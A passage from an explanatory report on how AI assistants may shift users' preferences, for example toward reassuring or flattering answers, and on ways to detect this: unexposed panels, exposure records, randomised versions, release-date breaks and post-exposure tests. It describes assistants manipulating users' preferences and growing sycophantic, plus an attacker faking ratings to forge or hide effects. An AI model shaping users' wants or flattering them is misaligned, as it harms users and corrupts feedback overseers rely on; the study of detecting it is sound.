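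People who still don't use chatbots are unrepresentative, as they tend to be older. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 77% of people aged 65 and over in the United States never use them, compared with 34% of those under 30. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) also found an age gap in a survey covering several countries, where 59% of people aged 18 to 24 had used generative AI in the past week, against 20% of those aged 55 and over.

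A company can correct for age by giving some people's answers more weight, but this requires a larger panel. Suppose 75% of its users are under 50 but only 25% of its unexposed recruits are. To match the users, it must count each younger recruit nine times as heavily as each older one. It then needs about 1,120 recruits to get the precision of 480 unweighted ones. Recruiting more young non-users would avoid this loss of precision.

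Neither approach accounts for why people avoid chatbots. Among Americans who never use them, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about their personal information, and 45% distrust of the accuracy of the answers. A 25-year-old who avoids chatbots may be the right age for the panel but still differ from users in what she wants from advice and in how a bad year would affect her. Most non-users are also likely to remain so for now, as 67% said they were unlikely to start within a year.

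The company could relax its definition and accept anyone who has not used its own assistant. Recruitment would be much easier, since even ChatGPT reached only 44% of US adults in the February survey. But a panel made up largely of people who use rival assistants would show how the product's influence differs from its competitors' and miss any influence they share. If every popular assistant increased people's desire for reassurance equally, the two panels would want the same amount of it.

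### Delayed access and earlier baselines

People whose access is delayed are a better comparison group than people who have rejected AI. A company launching a new assistant could verify everyone who signs up and randomly make half of them wait three months. Both groups want the product, and because assignment is random, their interest in AI, ages and natural trends should be similar on average. Random assignment doesn't prevent spillover, however, and people on the waiting list may use a rival assistant while they wait.

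The wait is also only three months. If preferences move steadily by 9 points over a year, they move only 2.25 points in that time, and detecting a change that small takes about 7,500 people per group. A large company could find that many willing users. A year-long wait would produce a larger effect, but it would probably drive many of them away, and those who stayed would be unusually patient or uninterested.

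Another option is to record preferences before launch and forecast how they would have developed without the system. Celli and colleagues show that such forecasts can identify the total effect of a policy even when it influences everyone, because they don't require an unaffected comparison group. They do assume that the earlier pattern would have continued. That is plausible over a few months but less so over several years, and a sudden wave of layoffs would make the forecast unreliable at any time.

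A forecast is more useful alongside an unexposed panel because the two methods have different weaknesses. Suppose a forecast based on earlier data was that 38.5% of people would prefer reassurance in December, but 43% of the unexposed panel did. The difference could mean that the assistant's influence had spread to the panel, or that something unexpected had happened that year. If the share had stayed near 38.5% among people in a similar country who had no contact with AI, the assistant's influence would be the more likely explanation.

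It is too late in most places to collect a baseline for general chatbots. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and even the PRISM answers from 2023 came from people who could already have used it. A company can now collect a baseline only from narrower groups before they start, such as speakers of a language in which assistants still work badly, future users of a new kind of product, or children who are not yet allowed to use an assistant.

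## Can provenance records detect induced change?

A company that cannot find enough unexposed people can instead compare users who had different amounts of exposure. Ordinary provenance records don't allow this comparison, because they show where a rating came from but not what influenced the person who gave it. Adding a record of each rater's exposure makes some useful tests possible. Their main weakness is that people choose how much to use an assistant, and heavy users may have been different from the start.

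### What provenance protects

Provenance methods protect training data against tampering. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) adapts a system for authenticating images, video and audio. The creator of a dataset computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, then puts the hash and a description of the data in a signed file called a manifest. Before training, a developer checks the signature, recomputes the hash and confirms that it matches. Manifests can refer to one another, so the developer can trace a model back to the datasets and software behind it.

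These checks expose an insider who edits the data after signing or an attacker who alters them in transit. They cannot show that the data were true when the creator signed them.

Newer systems record more about training but little about the people who give feedback. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a signed training record can cover: data and code versions, the software environment, training settings, hardware, and the run's times and outputs. The list does not include which AI systems the raters had been using. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating a signed record as proof of anything beyond the properties it covers.

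Provenance can also stop one source from dominating. In source-based learning, which Hoang (2024) discusses in *The poison of dimensionality*, the learner groups data by source and computes how each source's data would change the model. It then combines these proposed changes using a method that resists outliers, such as the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. An account with 10,000 ratings gets one proposed change, the same as an account with 20. Security then depends on the share of bad sources rather than the amount of bad data.

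Resistance to outliers may not be enough if examples aren't grouped by source. For simple linear models, and under some assumptions about the honest data, Hoang proves that an attacker who adds P false examples to H honest ones can make training settle on any model they choose, once the model has at least 169H²/P² parameters. With one false example for every 100 honest ones, that is about 1.7 million parameters. Hoang conjectures that grouping raises this threshold roughly in proportion to the number of examples per honest source. But attacks become easier when honest sources disagree with each other, as users do.

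### A genuine rating from a changed user

An assistant might lead a user who preferred frank answers in January to prefer reassuring ones by December. She then logs in to her own account, reads two answers and picks the reassuring one. Her signature is valid, the hash matches and the timestamp is correct. Every check rightly passes, because the rating is hers and nobody has altered it.

Grouping preference data by source doesn't reveal that the assistant has changed a user's preferences. Each user is one source among many, and if the assistant has changed most of them in the same way, the median has shifted too, so comparing one user with the median won't show the change.

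### What to record

To test for induced change, the company needs more than an exposure record. It also needs to know who wrote the answers it asked the person to compare, and how the same person answered earlier. Her record might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | What the company can test |
|---|---|---|
| Account and signature | Account 4471, valid | Whether the rating is genuine |
| Date of rating | 12 December | Whether preferences moved faster after a release |
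| Model versions used | Version 3 from January, version 4 from July | Whether the change follows a particular version |
| Amount of use | 96 hours since January | Whether people who used the assistant more changed more |
| Type of use | 70 hours on personal problems, 26 on work | Whether the change is concentrated where the assistant reassures people |
| Source of the rated answers | People wrote both | Whether she likes reassurance in general or only this assistant's version of it |
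| Earlier answers | Same 20 pairs: reassuring answer 8 times in January, 13 in December | Whether this person changed |

If the current assistant had written the rated answers, a shift in ratings towards reassurance might only mean that its reassuring answers had improved. Using the same pairs of human-written answers each time rules out this explanation.

Earlier answers are most useful if the company collects them before a person first uses the assistant. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed 7,955 users of a free chatbot site through about 140,000 conversations. Most people settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests within about five sessions. The study measured phrasing rather than preferences, but if preferences form anywhere near as quickly, a baseline collected in the second week already contains some of the assistant's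 influence.

### Dose and response

If the assistant changes people, those who use it more should generally change more. Suppose the share preferring reassurance rose by 4 points among people with 10 hours of use, 8 points among those with 50 hours and 13 points among those with 100 hours. A straight line fits these figures:

change = 3 + 0.1 × hours

If use caused the differences, the assistant moves people by a tenth of a point per hour, and the 3 points that remain at zero hours are drift. The company would then have estimated the natural path without finding anyone unexposed. But this assumes that the line continues down to zero hours, which is doubtful. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a moderately warm model had more effect on the desire for companionship than the warmest one.

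*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial in which participants could use ChatGPT for longer than the required five minutes a day. The heaviest users became more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less. But the researchers did not assign the extra time, and people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons might have chosen to use the chatbot more.

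### People choose their exposure

In both of the following cases, the assistant has no effect on anyone.

| Case | Group | Prefer reassurance, January | Prefer reassurance, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes differed beforehand | Heavy users | 56% | 56% |
| | Light users | 32% | 32% |
| Some people had a hard year | Heavy users | 40% | 52% |
| | Light users | 40% | 43% |

In the first case, some people have always liked comfort and pick the reassuring answer 80% of the time, while everyone else picks it 20% of the time. People who like comfort make up 60% of heavy users but only 20% of light users, because they enjoy the assistant more. Heavy users therefore picked the reassuring answer more often than light users in January, before anyone had used the assistant, and the gap is the same 24 points in December. If the company looked only at the December answers, it could mistake this gap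 for a strong effect of use.

Those earlier answers don't help in the second case. Everyone starts with a 40% chance of preferring reassurance, and a hard year raises it to 60%. A hard year also makes people use the assistant more, so 60% of the heavy users had one, compared with 15% of the light users. The share preferring reassurance therefore rises by 9 points more among heavy users, and the changes in individual records are real. The company would blame the assistant for changes the hard year caused. Precise dates might help if they showed that people's preferences had changed before their use increased.

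There is good evidence that heavy users differ from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, examined about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. People who later became frequent users already wrote more complex messages and brought different tasks in their earliest conversations, and individuals changed little after that. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who interacted with chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them at the follow-up. The longest exposure records will therefore tend to come from people who were already keen when they started.

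Statistical adjustment is the usual remedy, but it has done badly when researchers could check it against experiments. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, studied four Twitter features, including personalised notifications and the algorithmic feed. Each experiment withheld a feature from a random control group. Everyone else could turn the feature off, and between 1% and 10% did. The researchers then ignored the control group and compared people who kept the feature with people who turned it off, both directly and with three methods that adjust for other differences between them. All four approaches gave estimates far from the experimental result, and for three of the four features the estimated effect was in the wrong direction.

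Much richer records did not solve the problem at Facebook. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) had data from 663 advertising experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. For early steps towards a purchase, the median effect was an increase of 29% in the experiments but 83% according to the better of two adjustment methods. For the last steps, the figures were 5% and 24%. Extra detail helps only if it captures why some people received more exposure than others, and thousands of facts about a person can still leave that out.

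The assistant's own behaviour adds a second kind of selection, because it responds differently to different people. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, analysed when stored data can reveal a model's effect on people. A company must record what the model told each person, but even that may not be enough. Suppose a person's taste for reassurance follows this rule:

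taste = 0.3 × anxiety + 0.2 × reassurance received

If the assistant's reassurance equals anxiety in every record, the data show only that taste = 0.5 × anxiety. The data would be the same if the assistant had no influence and anxiety alone had an effect of 0.5.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect is identifiable under some conditions, such as randomness in the model's outputs. Chatbots usually sample their words, so their outputs are somewhat random. But over hundreds of conversations this randomness probably averages out, so two equally anxious people get about the same amount of reassurance. Deliberately varying how much reassurance each person gets would create a larger difference between them.

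### Breaks at release dates

Users don't choose when a company releases a new model, so release dates avoid some of this selection. If version 4 is more reassuring than version 3, preferences should start to move faster once people have it, perhaps two points a month instead of half a point. A sudden jump on release day would be weaker evidence, because it would more likely be a reaction to a new product than a change in what people want.

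The best-known analysis of this kind is *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority and then learn them again, until a population settles on a narrow and possibly false set of views.

The study begins with a mathematical model in which one AI system and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each of them receives noisy evidence in every round. The AI system gives weight λ₁ to each person's stated belief, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the AI system's. People treat its belief as independent evidence, although it already contains their own, so they count the same evidence twice. Each pass from people to the AI system and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is at most 1, new evidence eventually corrects early errors. If it is above 1, early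 errors gain weight and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights may be smaller in larger groups, since people trust each respondent in a poll of millions less than each friend they talk to.

They then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each playing a person with an opinion from a Reddit debate forum. Another copy acted as an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had damaged her legacy by not retiring from the US Supreme Court, and the average opinion on it moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the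 result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that real people would behave this way.

The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations on the same kind of free chatbot site that Zhu and colleagues studied. The version here had 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues used language models to extract the concepts in users' messages, and arranged them in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity was:

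diversity = 1 − log(average of S/s) / log S

S is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and s is the size of the smallest branch containing both concepts in a randomly chosen pair. Diversity is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it is 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair has a thousand concepts. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

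Diversity trends turned abruptly downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. For the last GPT-3.5 update, however, only two of six combinations of measure and data showed a statistically significant fall. The long-run trend in the diversity of value-related concepts also differed by model, falling over the year among GPT-4 conversations but rising among GPT-3.5 ones.

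A change in who used the site could produce a break. On Bing Copilot, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks in six months, and Hicke and Tomlinson traced such trends mainly to new users with different habits. Qiu and colleagues tried to rule this out by following the most active 1% of users and controlling for individual users. Diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two and narrowly missed significance on the main one (p = 0.07). WildChat also identifies people only by scrambled internet addresses, which several people can share and one person can change.

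People may also have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, as Qiu and colleagues accept, or used a new version for whatever it did better. Zhu and colleagues found that 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their phrasing again, so a new model can change how people write without changing what they value. They also found no sign that different users' phrasing was converging. Topics could still have become less diverse, so whether researchers find a loss of diversity depends on what they measure.

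Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage, which seems right. Even if the new versions did narrow what people talked about, retraining on earlier users may not have been the cause. A version that refused more political questions would have the same effect. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also only indirect evidence of their preferences. A company with exposure records could run a stronger test by asking people to choose between the same pairs of answers before and after a release, then checking whether their choices changed more among heavy users and not at all among people who had not yet received the new version.

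### Gaps in the record, and its cost

A company's log records only the use of its own product. Someone who spends two hours a month on its assistant and thirty on a rival would be classed as a light user. If the rival had a similar influence, comparing light and heavy users would underestimate the effect, as would happen if members of a supposedly unexposed panel secretly used the assistant. The company could ask people about their use of other products, but they may not remember it accurately. Logs also miss indirect exposure, such as when a user's husband reads her the assistant's advice.

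Detailed records also threaten privacy. The sample record shows that someone spent 70 hours on personal problems, and the dates alone might suggest when a marriage was failing. Leaving out the content of conversations helps only partly. *Attestream* (2026), a system for tracking who receives and trains on data, keeps the data out of its public records, but those records still expose patterns of activity under pseudonyms. Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot study used anonymous identifiers and data automatically stripped of personal details, and it reported only averages over more than 200 users.

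Cryptography may reduce what outsiders need to see. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proposals for certifying statistical properties of training data without revealing individual examples. A company might use this to prove to an auditor, for example, that 30% of its ratings came from people with less than ten hours of use. The company would still hold the underlying records. It could store broad bands of use instead of exact hours and dates, but then it would know less precisely how much people had used the assistant and when. It could also ask permission to keep the full record, but the people who refused might well be those who confide in the assistant most.

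## Can varying the system's behaviour reveal its effect?

A company can avoid the problem that people choose their own exposure by choosing it for them at random. Suppose it gives half of its new users a reassuring assistant and the other half a frank one. As in the month-long ChatGPT trial, drift should affect both halves about equally, so a lasting difference between them must come from the assistant or from chance. Write d for drift, and I_R and I_F for the changes that the reassuring and frank versions cause:

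difference between groups = (d + I_R) − (d + I_F) = I_R − I_F

Comparing the two versions cancels out both the drift and any influence they share, so the company would need a third group without the assistant to measure that shared influence.

### The CheckerBoard method

The detector that Gower-Winter and colleagues built applies this idea to a stream of cases that a model classifies, such as loan applications. A lender that approves a certain kind of applicant may attract more applicants like them. The method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, looks for such feedback in three stages:

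1. A fixed pattern replaces the model's predictions. It divides one feature of the cases, such as income, into bands and gives neighbouring bands opposite predictions. After a set number of cases, called the trial length, the predictions swap.
2. Within each trial, the method compares the first cases with the last ones (by default, the first and last 100 of 1,000). For each class of case, it measures how much the shares of correctly and incorrectly predicted cases changed between these two windows.
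3. A Mann-Whitney U test ranks all these changes together and checks whether those for correct predictions tend to rank above or below those for incorrect ones. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a detection.

A recession might bring in more applicants on low incomes, but its effect would not change direction each time the lender swapped its predictions, as a feedback loop's would.

The researchers knew of no real dataset with confirmed feedback of this kind, so they simulated it. They ran each setting 50 times, with 100,000 cases per run. Longer trials made detection more likely because the feedback had more time to build up. When there was no feedback, the method wrongly reported it in 0% to 20% of runs. The researchers consider this low, but a test with a 1% threshold should make this error in far fewer than 20% of runs.

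Ordinary drift seldom made the method's results wrong. Sudden changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps in predictions, and gradual changes had almost no effect. The researchers also note that if a cluster of cases happens to drift from one band to the next during a trial, the method may detect feedback where there is none or miss real feedback.

They then added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect for drinking water and loans, except when the feedback was very weak. Detection failed completely for credit-card transactions, where only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. A test of preferences could have a similar weakness. If an assistant strongly changed one user in a thousand and nobody else, comparing averages would probably miss it.

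### Why ordinary detectors cannot name the cause

An ordinary drift detector monitors a stream of data or a model's errors and raises an alarm when they change. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) notes that detectors must infer drift from a learner's performance because they cannot observe it directly. Some newer detectors also diagnose the type of drift. *What Changed?* (2026) tests whether detectors can tell real drift, a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, from virtual drift, a change in the inputs alone, but neither label identifies what caused the change.

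Gower-Winter and colleagues compared their method, CheckerBoard, with two ordinary detectors, ADWIN and DDM. ADWIN was better than CheckerBoard at detecting change caused by a deployed classifier, but it would also raise an alarm for change with an outside cause, such as a recession. DDM detects rising errors, and it missed the feedback in every test because the feedback sometimes made the classifier more accurate. An error monitor would likewise miss the effect of an assistant that made its users easier to please.

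Fast retraining can also hide a change. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) paired a quickly adapting classifier with a monitor that adds up errors until they reach a threshold. At one threshold, the monitor missed 8% of changes that initially raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50 points. The classifier adapted faster to the larger changes, so its errors disappeared before the total could reach the threshold.

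### When there is nothing left to detect

CheckerBoard can also miss feedback when a deployed classifier handles some of the cases, a limitation that matters more for a company with established users. Gower-Winter and colleagues gave a random share of the cases to a deployed classifier that always made the same prediction for the same band, and the rest to the checkerboard. The method detected the feedback in every run when the classifier received no cases, in 58% of runs when it received 25% of them, and in 4% when it received half.

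The classifier had saturated the data. Its constant predictions had made one class dominant in each band, after which the mix of cases hardly changed, much like the stable models in performative prediction. The classifier's influence was still keeping the data in that state, but the method relies on changes in the data and so could not detect it. A finer checkerboard, which forced some wrong predictions in every region, delayed saturation. Detection returned to 100% when the classifier had 25% of the cases, but only to 12% when it had half.

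A company that first looks for induced change in December could have the same problem. If its users' preference for reassurance has levelled off at 58%, further months of the same assistant will produce no change to measure. The company could randomly give half of them a frank version, but that tests whether the change reverses. In the linear example, a person whose taste would settle at 4 alone has settled at 6 with the assistant. If the company removes the assistant's lean for half of such people, the two halves will be 1.28 points apart after 20 rounds, which is as far as new users would have moved in that time. But this relies on people's tastes returning at a known rate. If they don't return at all, the two halves will not differ, and the company may wrongly conclude that the assistant never changed anyone. The experiment on X suggests this could happen, since switching the algorithm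 on moved political opinions but switching it off did not detectably move them back.

The best time to test is therefore when people first use an assistant, or when a new version is about to change their experience. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest using the checkerboard for every case at first, then gradually moving cases to the model. For an assistant, this would mean assigning versions at random from the first day and giving everyone the same version only after the measurements are complete.

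A newer method moves the test to before deployment. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign predictions by coin flip while collecting the first data, then compare the outcomes. If a share α₀ of people have the outcome after one prediction and α₁ after the other, the number of people they estimate for each group is:

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

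For shares of 43% and 52%, this formula gives about 237 people per group, roughly half the 480 required in the two-panel comparison for the same gap. The number is lower because the formula gives the sample size at which the expected result only just reaches significance, so a company that used it would miss a real effect about half the time.

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the people available. They found an example in data from a Japanese fashion site, which had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of a page. Position affected clicks in the men's data, but so slightly that they detected the effect in only 52% of samples of 100,000. They found no effect in the women's data.

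### Choosing now and wanting later

A change in clicks is a change in what people do at that moment. Someone may click on an item of clothing because it is in the middle of the page and still have the same taste in clothes the next day. Most randomised tests by large platforms measure this kind of short-term effect.

*Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations* (Sato, 2021) defines the effect of a recommendation as the difference between what a person does with it and without it. A system can look influential by predicting what people would have done anyway. In data that Sato simulated from shopping records, people bought 19% of the items that one model recommended, the highest rate of the three models compared. But that model's recommendations raised the chance of purchase by only 3 percentage points, the smallest effect of the three.

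Spotify measures what people do without a recommendation by withholding some at random. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) used these data to predict whether a listener would find the recommended music or podcast unaided. The company then showed a recommendation only if the person was likely to play it with the recommendation and unlikely to play it without. In a test on millions of users, this reduced recommendations by 7% with no significant fall in listening to recommended content.

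The researchers could not subtract one listening rate from the other because Spotify credited a recommendation with plays in the next few minutes or hours, but allowed two days for people to find the content themselves. Tests on assistants could have the same problem if they recorded one group's choices during a conversation and another's days later. Spotify also randomised individual recommendations, so the same listener received some and missed others. This can measure the effect of one recommendation, but it cannot distinguish people whose tastes the system has changed from those whose tastes it hasn't.

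Netflix instead randomised users into eight groups of about a million, in an experiment described in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026). For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, and fewer from others. The researchers used the results to check a model of viewers' choices, which predicted fairly well how viewing would move between titles. According to the model, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they will watch it.

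These measurements come from the weeks when the recommendations were different, so they show the effect of recommending a title. A viewer who watched more unscripted shows in those weeks may or may not have acquired a taste for them. Netflix could test this with its groups, because each person had the same treatment for five weeks. The company would need to give everyone the same selection afterwards and see whether the groups still chose differently.

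For an assistant, the equivalent of a boost is a graded change in behaviour, such as the five levels of warmth in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Users can undo their assigned level by asking the chatbot to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, models that had only written instructions to be warm or cold shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the model with a strong steering vector shifted by less than 0.25. But the vector also raised the model's sycophancy score, from 37% at the coldest test setting to 89% at the warmest, though these settings were more extreme than those in the trial. Some of the effects that the researchers attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore come from flattery.

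### Measuring preferences after exposure ends

Google developed a way to isolate lasting effects when it studied how ads change people's willingness to click on later ones. It gave two groups different treatments, usually for about three months, and then gave both the same treatment (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). Any difference that remains between the groups in this "post-period" must come from their earlier treatments. Partly because of such studies, Google halved the number of ads in its mobile search over two years.

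To get results before the treatment ended, the company also gave it to another set of users for one randomly chosen day at a time. On that day they saw the same kind of page as the long-term group but lacked its months of experience, so comparing the two groups showed how much the long-term group had changed. This method works less well for an assistant. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows that the comparison is biased when the system adapts to each person. An assistant that remembers three months of someone's troubles will answer them differently from how it answers a newcomer, even if both use the same version.

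A test of preferences should therefore use material that the assistant neither writes nor selects. The company could proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone uses the assistant, ask everyone to choose between the same pairs of reassuring and frank answers, all written by people.
2. Randomly assign each person to the reassuring or frank version for three months.
3. End everyone's use on the same day.
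4. Show everyone the same pairs a week later and again after three months, with no assistant present.

The results might look like this:

| When people chose | Reassuring version | Frank version | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use, on neutral pairs | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| During use, between answers the assistant offered | 57% | 44% | 13 |
| A week after use, on neutral pairs | 49% | 43% | 6 |
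| Three months after use, on neutral pairs | 46% | 43% | 3 |

A company that measured only choices during use would report an effect of 13 points. Much of that gap could reflect which answers the system offered. The 6 points that remain after a week are a change in the users themselves, and half of that change has faded three months later. Some of what remains may be a change in users' beliefs about accuracy, so the company could tell everyone how accurate each kind of answer tends to be and then ask for their preferences again.

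By the formula used for the panels, the 6-point gap needs about 1,080 people in each group and the 3-point gap about 4,300.

Giving everyone the same assistant after the trial, as in Google's design, would start to erase the difference. With the rates in the linear example, a gap between two people shrinks by 5% per round if neither uses an assistant and by 15% if both use the same unchanging one. After ten rounds, 60% of the gap would remain without an assistant and 20% with one.

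Uneven dropout between groups can also distort the result, as it may have in the ChatGPT trial, so the company should survey everyone it assigned to a group, including those who left. Heavier use is not a safe substitute for asking people, because worse search results make people search more at first and leave later, as *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* points out.

### Keeping the groups apart

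Influence can spread between the groups through conversation, as it can between exposed and unexposed panels. It can also spread through training if the company retrains both versions on ratings from everyone. Ratings from the reassuring group would then make the frank version more reassuring, and the difference between the groups would shrink.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, 2023) calls this "symbiosis bias" and confirms with a large test on a global recommender that it occurs in practice. One remedy is to train each version only on its own group's data, but this leaves each with less to learn from. A simpler option is to stop retraining both versions during the test, but this measures the influence of a fixed assistant, and retraining can make the long-run change much larger.

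An attacker who treats the two groups differently is harder to deal with. Suppose neither version changes anyone's preference, so that 43% of real people in both groups prefer reassurance, and an attacker controls 10% of the accounts in each. If those accounts always choose reassurance, the measured preference for reassurance will be 48.7% in both groups, and the comparison will correctly show no effect. But the attacker can probably tell from the assistant's tone which version each account has. If the attacker's accounts choose reassurance in the reassuring group and frankness in the frank group, the figures will be 48.7% and 38.7%, a gap of 10 points caused entirely by false answers. The opposite strategy could hide a real effect.

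Gower-Winter and Krempl assume that recorded outcomes are reliable, so their method does not protect against false answers. Verifying people before assigning them would help keep such answers out.

### What the tests cost people

A company can find out whether an assistant changes people only by letting it change some of them. CheckerBoard requires deliberately wrong predictions, and its successor requires random ones. Such predictions are tolerable when they decide where a shirt appears on a web page, but not when they inform a choice between curative and palliative care, one of the examples Gower-Winter and Krempl discuss. They suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate if its effect is too subtle to detect with an acceptable number of interventions and no other method can find it. This standard is demanding but not absurd for a system that retrains, because an effect too small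 to detect in a short trial can build up over many rounds.

Withholding the system can also harm people. Fybish and Susnjak discuss hold-out sets, in which some patients receive standard care whatever a model predicts, and note that these are hard to arrange when the model forecasts readmission or death. Withholding an assistant that helps lonely or anxious people raises a milder version of the same problem.

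The company can lower the risk by comparing the assistant it already plans to release only with a less influential one, so that the test gives nobody a more influential assistant than they would otherwise have had. If it plans to release a reassuring assistant, for example, it can give that version to half of its new users and a less reassuring one to the other half. Because these users are new, their preferences will not yet have levelled off. The company would still have to watch for people who needed comfort but found the assistant blunt, and let them switch.

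Informed consent is possible, but it may affect the results. Kirk and colleagues obtained it from every participant, put a button for reporting harm in each conversation and explained the purpose of the research at the end. People who know that a study is about reassurance may answer differently, and those who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. A company could tell people beforehand that the versions differ in style and that their preferences might change, then explain the details after the last set of ratings.

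Outside researchers can run some of these tests themselves. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a randomised experiment that used a browser extension to measure how the position of search results affects clicks. A similar extension could perhaps remove reassuring phrases from an assistant's answers for a random half of volunteers, so researchers would not need the company's agreement. The delay is harder to avoid, because three months of use and three months of follow-up take half a year, and by then the company may have replaced both versions.

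## When is an induced preference a legitimate signal?

Suppose the company knows from its experiments that its assistant caused the whole rise in users' preference for reassuring answers, from 40% to 58%. It still has to decide whether to give those users what they want. The December ratings may be accurate evidence of their wishes, but the company must also ask whether those wishes have authority, meaning that they give it a reason to act on them. Feedback is a legitimate signal only if it is accurate and the preference behind it has authority.

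### What a rating is for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that human ratings can play in training: extension, evidence and authority. Induced preference change causes a different problem in each role.

Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT, an early assistant, this way when they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If an assistant changes the raters' preferences, their answers move away from the designers' standard, and the designers can overrule them. This works only while the designers' own views stay the same, and an assistant could change those too, since designers also use assistants.

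When ratings serve as evidence, they give designers a reason to believe something about the facts or about what a community thinks. The 58% is good evidence of what users like, but it may be poor evidence of which answers are correct, because the assistant has influenced the raters. If 101 raters each have a 60% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all took their opinion from the assistant, the majority is right only as often as the assistant is.

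Ratings with authority give designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, much as a legislature's vote does. Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no such authority, but a random or representative group could have it if the company agreed to be bound by its ratings. The group must also be independent. Choosing raters who agree with the designers, or overruling those who don't, destroys that independence. An assistant that changes raters' minds could destroy it too, even if nobody at the company intended it. The users who happen to click a thumbs-up button are also not a representative group.

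A preference induced by an AI assistant can be a good reason to change how it answers the user who holds that preference, but a bad reason to retrain it for everyone. A user has authority over her own affairs, even if she isn't typical of other users. If she asks for comfort after a bad day, that is a reason to comfort her, even if the assistant caused her to want it. But her authority covers only her own conversations. When a company pools everyone's ratings to train the assistant, the preferences of users it has changed also affect how it responds to new users, who never asked for this.

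Companies have an incentive to blur these roles. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents ratings as the independent judgement of outsiders while keeping much of the control. A company would be doing something similar if it caused its users to prefer flattery and then cited that preference to defend a flattering assistant.

### Present, past and untouched preferences

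The simplest rule is to count a user's present preferences, whatever caused them. Every preference has causes, and people don't dismiss a love of opera because a teacher instilled it. The user who holds the preference now is also the one who will read the answer. A company that overrode her wishes because it disapproved of how she came to have them would be paternalistic.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster raises the classic difficulty for this rule by asking why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of justice if people adjust their wants to what they can get. A fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would then see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. If people adapted completely to whatever they had, every policy would satisfy them equally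 well, so their satisfaction would give no guidance on which policy to choose. Similarly, users of an assistant that rarely gives frank answers might stop wanting them, and their high ratings would then partly reflect how little the assistant had offered.

Giving earlier preferences a veto would prevent a company from benefiting in this way. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A veto protects her from the assistant's influence if it has spent months soothing her worries about her health, but if she has simply reconsidered, the veto holds her to a preference she no longer has.

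A veto can also preserve a harmful preference. Another of their characters, Charlie, starts using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that followed his initial preferences might encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor hinder legitimate ones.

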